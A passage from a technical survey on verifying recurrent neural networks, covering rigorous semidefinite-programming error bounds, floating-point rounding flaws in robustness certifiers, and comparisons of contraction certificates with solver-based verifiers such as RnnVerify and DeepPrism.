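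Minimising a gain bound is a problem because it drives the solution to the boundary. The remedy is to fix $\gamma$ slightly above the minimum, require $M \succeq \varepsilon I$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$, and solve again. Jansson, Chaykin and Keil automate a similar procedure in *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*. Their algorithm computes a rigorous lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue. If this bound is negative where it must be nonnegative, the algorithm tightens the constraint and calls the solver again. It repeats this until the check succeeds, the tightened problem seems infeasible, or it reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

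Jansson's software package VSDP can prove that a semidefinite program has no solution. For a recurrent network, such a proof would show that no certificate of the chosen form exists, which a solver's "infeasible" message alone does not establish. Jansson reports that the extra computing time is often negligible.

Some problems have no strict solution. The conditions

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & x \\ x & 2 \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0, \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 2x & 2 \\ 2 & x \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0$$

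require $x \le \sqrt2$ and $x \ge \sqrt2$, so the only solution is irrational and no rounding to a fraction can work. Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata (2024), in *Certifying Solutions of Degenerate Semidefinite Programs*, develop a method for such cases that uses a system of polynomial equations instead of rounding. Degenerate problems are not rare. Monniaux (2009), in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach*, shows that they generally arise when one reduces conjunctions of polynomial inequalities to semidefinite programs. Jansson and colleagues cite a study of 85 problems from a standard test library that found 32 to be ill-posed. For contraction and gain certificates, accepting a slightly larger $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ usually avoids the difficulty.

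The margin also determines how much the weights may change after certification. Replacing $W$ by $W + \Delta W$ moves the eigenvalues of $M$ by at most $\|Q\,\Delta W\|$. In a 64-neuron network with weights of about 0.11 and $Q = I$, rounding to single precision changes $M$ by less than $5\cdot10^{-7}$, but a coarse format with errors of up to 0.0005 per weight could change it by 0.032.

Direct parameterizations need this check too. Their $\varepsilon I$ term provides a margin, but computing and exporting the weights introduces rounding error. For instance, the weights in the earlier one-state example are 2/7 and 4/7, which no binary format stores exactly. Running the three-step check on the exported weights determines whether the guarantee still holds.

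### Errors in certifying programs

The checking program can also contain mistakes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three flaws in a published certifier by Leino and colleagues. Leino's certifier handles feed-forward classifiers, not recurrent networks, and compares the winning score's lead with a Lipschitz bound, as described earlier.

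One flaw came from rounding. For a network with two weights of about $\pm10^{-38}$, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and so certified every output against input changes of any size, even though the predicted class changes at an input of zero. Another flaw made the program certify any output whose class scores were all equal, although the slightest input change can then alter the class.

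The most damaging flaw was a small constant, $10^{-9}$, that the program added to avoid division by zero. It made the program underestimate the norms of layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those of the next. This hardly changed what the network computed, but the certifier then certified 98.42 per cent of the test images as both correctly classified and robust to changes of size 1.58. The team found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

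Even without this bug, the program's use of the power method to compute norms was unsafe. The power method starts with a random vector $v$, repeatedly replaces it with $W^\top W v$, and estimates the spectral norm as $|Wv|/|v|$. The norm is the largest value of this ratio over all vectors, so the estimate can be too small but never too large. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretching, the method may never find that direction.

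For a recurrent network, such an underestimate can make growth look like contraction. Let $W = \mathrm{diag}(1.005,\,0.995)$ and start from $v = (0.1,\,1)$. After ten iterations the power method estimates the norm as 0.995, so the network seems to pass the norm test, but with ReLU a difference between two trajectories in the first neuron grows by 0.5 per cent per step.

Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead. It starts with $M_0 = W$, computes $M_{k+1} = M_k^\top M_k$, and bounds the norm by

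$$\|W\| \le \|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each multiplication squares the spectral norm, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the result is always an upper bound. In the example it gives 1.044 after three iterations and 1.005 after ten. Rump (2011), in *Verified Bounds for Singular Values, in Particular for the Spectral Norm*, presents further ways to obtain reliable bounds.

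The certifier is written in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks that a program meets its specification, and it uses exact fractions throughout. It certified 95.74 per cent of the digit images at a radius of 0.3, only slightly fewer than the 95.76 per cent certified by the unverified program. Computing time was a bigger problem, since bounding the norms took 17 minutes for the digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. The proof also takes a few standard facts about matrices as axioms and assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers.

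### Running a certified network in floating point

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that this last assumption can fail. For all three networks tested, he found inputs that the verified certifier declared robust although the network, running in single precision, classified a nearby input differently. He found such pairs only at distances between about $4\cdot10^{-8}$ and $2\cdot10^{-6}$. At the usual distances, no certified test image failed.

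An attacker who controls the weights can produce much larger errors. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic almost nothing changes, but in single precision the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The accuracy remained 98.33 per cent and the certifier still accepted 9,549 test images, of which at least 24 had false certificates. A modified CIFAR-10 network had at least 370 false certificates. Biases also cancel in the contraction condition, so a recurrent certificate wouldn't reveal this manipulation either.

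A larger Lipschitz constant can't repair the problem, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the constant for the exact network and separately bounds the distance between the exact and the computed result. If $D_{\ell-1}$ bounds this distance before layer $\ell$, then afterwards it is at most

$$D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell.$$

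The factor $\alpha_\ell$ is slightly larger than the norm of the layer's weights, and $\beta_\ell$ accounts for the layer's own rounding error. The method also checks that no number overflows. An input passes only if the highest score leads by more than the usual requirement plus the rounding errors at both the original and the changed input.

This lowered the share of certified inputs by 0.2 to 6 percentage points on five of six networks, and from 46.1 to 18.9 per cent on the sixth, the CIFAR-10 network. Comparing the network with a double-precision run gave tighter error bounds and raised the share to 33.0 per cent. The method certified no inputs in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray also adapted Gram iteration to floating-point arithmetic with rigorous error bounds, which cut the norm computation for CIFAR-10 from 19 hours to about 20 seconds.

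In a recurrent network, the same recursion runs for as long as the sequence does. Measure distance in a norm in which the exact update $f$ contracts by the factor $\alpha$ at every step. Let the computed state satisfy $\hat h_{t+1} = f(\hat h_t, u_t) + r_t$, where the rounding error $r_t$ has norm at most $\delta$. Then

$$\|\hat h_{t+1} - h_{t+1}\| \le \alpha\,\|\hat h_t - h_t\| + \delta.$$

If both states start equal, their distance never exceeds

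$$\frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}.$$

An error of $10^{-7}$ per step with $\alpha = 0.99$ therefore accumulates to at most $10^{-5}$, at any sequence length. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound would reach 0.1 after a million steps. In the ordinary Euclidean norm, the bound is multiplied by the factor $K$ from the definition of contraction. For the two-neuron network with $K = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.61$, an error of $10^{-7}$ per step accumulates to at most $2.6\cdot10^{-6}$.

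The guaranteed value of $\delta$ can be much larger than $10^{-7}$. In the 64-neuron network with weights of $\pm0.1125$ and tanh activations, the standard worst-case bound on the single-precision error in each neuron's weighted sum is about $2.7\cdot10^{-5}$. Across all neurons this gives $\delta \approx 2\cdot10^{-4}$, and with $\alpha = 0.9$ the total error is at most about 0.002. Actual errors are usually much smaller because many of them cancel. Rounding errors also grow with the size of the numbers, so no fixed $\delta$ is valid for a ReLU network without a bound on its states. If the certificate holds only in a region, the analyst also has to treat rounding as a disturbance that could push the state out of that region.

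With rounding, contraction also no longer guarantees that two runs with the same inputs converge completely. Each computed run can be off by up to $\delta/(1-\alpha)$, so the two are only certain to end up within $2\delta/(1-\alpha)$ of each other. This gap makes Steifer's parity tracker possible, since it stores its bit in the last representable digit. For a selective state-space model such as Mamba, no $\alpha$ below 1 covers every input, so the formula gives no bound.

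No published certificate for a recurrent network appears to have passed all of these checks, from the solver's output to the deployed program. Murray proved his theory in Rocq (formerly Coq), but only for feed-forward networks, and his certifier is a separate Python program without a formal proof. The theory also excludes tanh and the logistic function, because computing them introduces additional rounding errors. The tool in *Certified Roundoff Error Bounds Using Semidefinite Programming* (Magron, Constantinides and Donaldson, 2016) can prove rounding error bounds for programs that use such functions, and it provides Coq proofs for polynomial programs, but it does not support loops. A complete proof for a plain ReLU network would mainly require combining a rigorous definiteness check, a bound on the states and the recursion above. LSTMs and GRUs would also need proven error bounds for their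 activations and for the products in their gates.

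## How certificates compare with solver-based verifiers

Even a rigorously checked certificate proves only certain kinds of property, such as a limit on how far apart two runs can drift. A solver-based verifier checks a specific property of one network, for example that no recording close to a given one makes a speaker-recognition network misidentify the speaker. It translates the network and a violation of the property into constraints, then searches for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the network has the property.

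### One neuron, three kinds of proof

Consider the neuron

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_t + u_t), \qquad 0 \le u_t \le 1, \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

A norm certificate uses $|h_{t+1}| \le 0.5\,|h_t| + 1$, which gives $|h_t| \le 2$ at every step.

Unrolling gives the exact maximum for each length $t$, which is $2 - 2^{1-t}$ (1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on). These values approach 2, but checking every length one at a time would never finish.

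The third proof is by induction. If $h_t$ lies between 0 and 2, then so does $0.5\,h_t + u_t$, and hence $h_{t+1}$. The run starts in this interval, so it never leaves. A solver can verify the induction step with one query on one copy of the neuron, which checks whether any $h$ in $[0,2]$ and $u$ in $[0,1]$ give a next state outside $[0,2]$. None do, which proves both $h_t \le 2$ and $h_t \ge 0$. A norm certificate cannot express $h_t \ge 0$, because a bound on $|h|$ that allows a state also allows its negative.

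This limitation comes from the norm and does not affect every semidefinite program. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019) describes sets by quadratic inequalities with a constant term, which can represent boxes. The interval $[0,2]$, for instance, is the set where $h(2-h) \ge 0$. With $v = 0.5h + u$ and $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$,

$$w(2-w) = \tfrac12\,w(2-h) + w(1-u) + w(v-w).$$

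The last term is zero for ReLU, and the other two are products of non-negative numbers. The next state therefore also lies in $[0,2]$.

Now suppose the state must never exceed 1.9. The norm certificate proves only a bound of 2, so it cannot determine whether this limit holds. A complete solver verifies the limit for four steps, where the maximum is 1.875. At five steps it finds a counterexample, since an input of 1 at every step drives the state to 1.9375. The solver is complete at each length, but a proof for one length does not cover longer sequences.

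### From unrolling to invariants

Unrolling makes one copy of the network for each time step, so 8 neurons over 20 steps become 160. A mixed-integer solver then gives each ReLU a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't, and searches through the combinations. This verification problem is NP-complete for feedforward ReLU networks, and the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

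Bound propagation avoids the search by enclosing each activation between two straight lines. For example, if a ReLU's input $v$ lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between $0.5v$ and $0.5v + 0.5$. The recurrence carries the resulting error into the next step, where it can grow. Splitting reduces this error by treating $v \le 0$ and $v \ge 0$ as separate cases, since ReLU is exactly linear in each. But splitting $k$ neurons can produce $2^k$ cases.

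Exact set propagation follows the set of possible states from step to step. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) represent this set by star sets. A star set consists of a centre plus combinations of fixed vectors, with linear inequalities on the coefficients. Whenever a ReLU's input can have either sign, the star set splits in two, so a network with $n$ hidden and $p$ output neurons may produce $2^{Tn+p}$ sets after $T$ steps. Their exact method was still 10 times faster than RNSVerify, an earlier tool based on unrolling. A version that encloses the states more loosely was 100 to 5,000 times faster than earlier tools.

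Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, automated the induction argument in a tool called RnnVerify. It keeps a single copy of the network and turns the stored state into ordinary inputs, with one more input for the time step $t$. It then looks for limits on each stored value $m$ of the form

$$\alpha_l\,(t-1) \le m \le \alpha_u\,(t-1).$$

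RnnVerify sends two queries to Marabou, a solver for feedforward networks. The first checks that the limits carry over to the next step, and the second checks that they imply the desired property. If the first query fails, the limits are too tight, and if the second fails, they may be too loose. In either case, RnnVerify adjusts them and tries again.

These limits can work for networks that have no contraction certificate. In an example by Jacoby and colleagues, the neuron $h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_t + u_t)$ receives inputs between −3 and 3. Its state can grow without bound, but the invariant $m \le 3(t-1)$ proves that it stays at or below 15 for the first five steps.

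The same limits are loose for a network whose state converges. For the neuron with recurrent weight 0.5, the tightest upper limit of this form is $m \le t-1$, so the second query can only prove that the new state is at most $(t+1)/2$. After 100 steps this bound is 50.5, although the state never reaches 2 and a constant limit would be exact in the long run.

### The RnnVerify benchmark

Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six ReLU networks for speaker recognition, each with about 220 neurons including the inputs and outputs. Most neurons were in layers without memory, and each recurrent layer had only two, four or eight memory units. They chose 25 inputs at random and held each one constant over time. The perturbation could change every entry by up to 0.01 at each step. Testing each network on each input at every sequence length from 2 to 20 steps made 2,850 queries.

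RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries, or 67 per cent, and left the other 931 undecided. The median time was 5.39 seconds and the longest was 5,701 seconds. The success rate generally fell with input length, as one would expect when the limits on the states keep widening but the states themselves do not. Each query checked only whether the runner-up could overtake the winning speaker, so a proof does not rule out that one of the other 18 speakers could.

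The comparison with RNSVerify used a smaller network that met the older tool's technical restrictions. On one query with 180 steps, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours. RnnVerify was therefore more than 34,000 times faster, but only on one query and one small network.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) combines bound propagation with selective splitting. A gradient-based score estimates how much each neuron influences the result, and the method considers only the five highest-scoring neurons whose input can change sign. It splits those from earlier time steps first, because their errors pass through more of the recurrence.

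Lin and Hong increased the perturbation in steps of 0.001 until plain bound propagation failed, then tried splitting at that size. A success may therefore extend the certified radius by as little as 0.001. For networks with 64 ReLU neurons that read CIFAR-10 images as sequences, splitting succeeded for 32 of 50 images at 8 steps, but only 12 of 50 at 32 steps. On pen strokes with 45 steps, it succeeded for 3 of 50. For small LSTMs at 7 steps, it succeeded in 8 to 15 of 50 attempts. They show running times only in graphs, in which splitting always takes longer than plain bound propagation.

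LSTMs are harder to enclose because their gates multiply two varying signals. The product $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ forms a curved surface, and a verifier has to place one plane above it and one below. The earlier verifier Prover chose the two planes separately. DeepPrism, introduced in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), chooses them together to keep the volume and surface area of the body between them small. It certified more inputs than Prover in almost every test.

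DeepPrism certified 83 of 100 MNIST images and Prover certified 45 at a perturbation of 0.012, for an LSTM with one layer of 32 units and four steps. The counts fell to 59 and 25 with three layers, and to 53 and 14 with one layer and seven steps. Dividing the surface into smaller pieces helps at larger perturbations. For a two-layer network and a perturbation of 0.020, using 16 rectangles instead of two triangles raised the certified share from 18 to 64 per cent and the time from 14 to 38 seconds. Lin and colleagues do not report how many of the uncertified images an attack could change, so the failures to certify may reflect loose bounds or real vulnerability.

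Zhang and Xu compute exact reachable sets for a control loop in which one ReLU network models the plant and another acts as the controller. They represent these sets as hybrid zonotopes, which use both continuous and binary variables. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds one binary variable, so a single description of moderate size replaces an exponentially long list of pieces. Checking whether the set intersects an unsafe region requires a mixed-integer solver, which can still take exponential time.

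The method also works backwards. It records each starting state together with the state it leads to, so it can find every start that ends in a given unsafe region. The example models two carts connected by springs, with 4 memory units for the plant and 8 for the controller. Up to the fifth step, at most nine ReLUs had an undecided sign. The method found the starting states that lead to a chosen unsafe region and constructed the unsafe sequences. To save time, a user can limit the number of binary variables and enclose the remaining ReLUs with straight lines, which gives a larger but still valid set.

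The table shows a selection of these results.

| Method | Recurrent part | Steps | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RnnVerify | one or two ReLU layers of 2 to 8 units | 2–20 | 67% of 2,850 queries | median 5.4 s |
| Splitting, Lin and Hong | 64 ReLU neurons | 8 | 32 of 50 after plain bounds failed | graphs only |
| Splitting, Lin and Hong | 64 ReLU neurons | 32 | 12 of 50 after plain bounds failed | graphs only |
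| DeepPrism | LSTM, one layer of 128 units | 4 | 93 of 100 | 6.2 s |
| DeepPrism | LSTM, one layer of 32 units | 7 | 53 of 100 | 3.0 s |
| Hybrid zonotopes | ReLU layers of 4 and 8 units | 5 | exact sets for one example | not reported |

These rows do not rank the methods, since the networks, perturbations and definitions of success all differ.

### Point by point

| | Contraction and gain certificates | Unrolling with a complete solver, exact sets | Bound propagation with splitting | Invariant inference |
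|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | every length | a chosen length | a chosen length | every length if the invariant is independent of time |
| Typical question | forgetting, gain, bounded states | linear conditions on inputs and outputs | can the predicted class change? | linear conditions on inputs and outputs |
| Inputs covered | all, or all in a region | a chosen set | all near a chosen sequence | a chosen set |
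| Activations | known slope limits; gates need separate conditions | piecewise linear; others by approximation | ReLU, tanh, logistic, LSTM gates | ReLU in RnnVerify |
| Counterexample | no | yes | no | not directly |
| Complete | no | yes, at the chosen length | no, with a limited number of splits | no |
| What limits size | the unknowns in $P$ and the multipliers | undecided ReLUs, added up over all steps | splits and steps | proving the invariant |
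| Source of looseness | one proof for a whole class of activations | none if the activations are piecewise linear | straight lines around each activation | the shape of the invariant |

Solver-based verifiers can check much more than a bound on one output. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) check statements in temporal logic, such as "the agent always stays in the safe region" or "it reaches its target and remains there long enough". Their method covers several agents with recurrent networks in an uncertain environment. Every statement about a fixed number of steps is decidable if the whole system is piecewise linear, but statements about all future steps are undecidable in general.

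Hosseini and colleagues still use solvers to prove some statements about runs of unlimited length, so the limited horizon comes from unrolling rather than from solvers themselves. Their proofs use either invariants or a search for a lasso, a finite path that returns to an earlier state and so describes an infinite run. For statements about a fixed number of steps, their method was faster than earlier ones in every test, by up to a factor of ten.

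Contraction compares two runs of a network, so a solver needs two copies of the network to check it. The solver can then test whether one step always shrinks the distance between their states in a weighted maximum norm, which keeps the query piecewise linear for ReLU networks. If this holds throughout an invariant region, the result applies to sequences of every length. The solver must still be given a suitable norm, which a certificate search can provide.

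Only a counterexample shows that a property is false. A network may have the property even when no certificate exists, as the earlier example with both weight rows equal to $(3,-3)$ showed. An "unknown" from bound propagation or invariant inference is also inconclusive, as is a timeout from a complete solver.

A yes-or-no answer also does not show how widespread a violation is. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the share of an agent's feasible hidden states that leads to unwanted behaviour. It proves that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a difficult search problem.

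A gain certificate can be loose even for a single step, because it must hold for every input and every activation function in its class. Bound propagation uses the actual activation function near one input sequence, but its errors can accumulate with length. Interval arithmetic, its simplest form, shows this most clearly because it discards the relations between neurons. One example is a two-neuron ReLU network whose recurrent weight matrix is 0.9 times a rotation by 45 degrees, with biases that keep both neurons active. Over 20 steps, the Euclidean distance between two runs shrinks to 12 per cent of its initial value, but the intervals widen by 27 per cent per step and end up more than 100 times as wide as they began. Linear bound propagation avoids this growth as long as no ReLU's input changes sign, because it carries the linear relations between neurons from step to step.

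### No direct comparison on recurrent networks

No published study appears to have run both a contraction or gain certificate and a solver-based verifier on the same recurrent networks. The closest is *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022), which compared a mixed-integer method with one based on a Lipschitz bound for networks that imitate predictive controllers. The mixed-integer method proved asymptotic stability in cases where the Lipschitz method proved only input-to-state stability (ISS) or no stability at all. This shows how much information can be lost by using a single Lipschitz constant, but the result does not extend to certificates that analyse the recurrence itself.

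A fair comparison would also have to measure perturbations in the same way. Lin and Hong allow a Euclidean change of a given size at every step, whereas an incremental gain applies to the total change over all steps. If the change is 0.01 at each of 32 steps, the total is about 0.057. The winning class would then need a lead of 0.40 to be safe under a gain of 5, but only 0.07 under a step-by-step bound of 5. The choice of certificate alone could decide whether the solver appears to do better.

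### Combining the two

A certificate can supply the starting set for a solver. For the neuron with recurrent weight 0.5, the norm certificate proves that the state always lies in $[-2,2]$. A solver that checks one step from this interval finds that the next state lies in $[0,2]$. Together, the two results prove $h_t \ge 0$ for sequences of any length, without anyone having to guess the invariant. The same query proves $h_{t+1} \ge 0.5\,h_t$, so the state never loses more than half its value in one step.

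For larger networks, a query over a few steps can start from an invariant set in the same way. Boxes from the $|W|$ test are easy to use because they consist of linear inequalities. If a solver accepts only linear inequalities, an invariant ellipsoid must be enclosed in a box, whose corners may add states that cause false alarms. A counterexample may also start from a state in the set that the network never reaches, so it needs to be checked from the true starting state. The truncation bound derived earlier can also extend a finite check to every length.

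Bounds from a solver can also help find a certificate, by narrowing the slope ranges in the semidefinite program (SDP). In the earlier network, both weight rows equal $(3,-3)$. If its neurons start at zero, have no bias and receive the same input between 0 and 1, a solver can prove by induction that the two states are always equal, so the terms $3h_1$ and $-3h_2$ cancel. Each ReLU then receives only the input, which is never negative, so its slope between any two such runs is 1 instead of anything from 0 to 1. The difference between two runs now follows a linear system with $W^2 = 0$, so a certificate exists.

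The benefit of narrowing the slope bounds depends on the network, and it was small in the three-tank RNN-SDP experiment. The narrowed bounds are valid only in the region that the solver analysed, so that region must be invariant for both runs.

An ISS certificate can also support sampling, by proving that the range of outputs is bounded. Bonassi and colleagues point out that the scenario approach, the simulation-based estimate described earlier, requires such a proof first.
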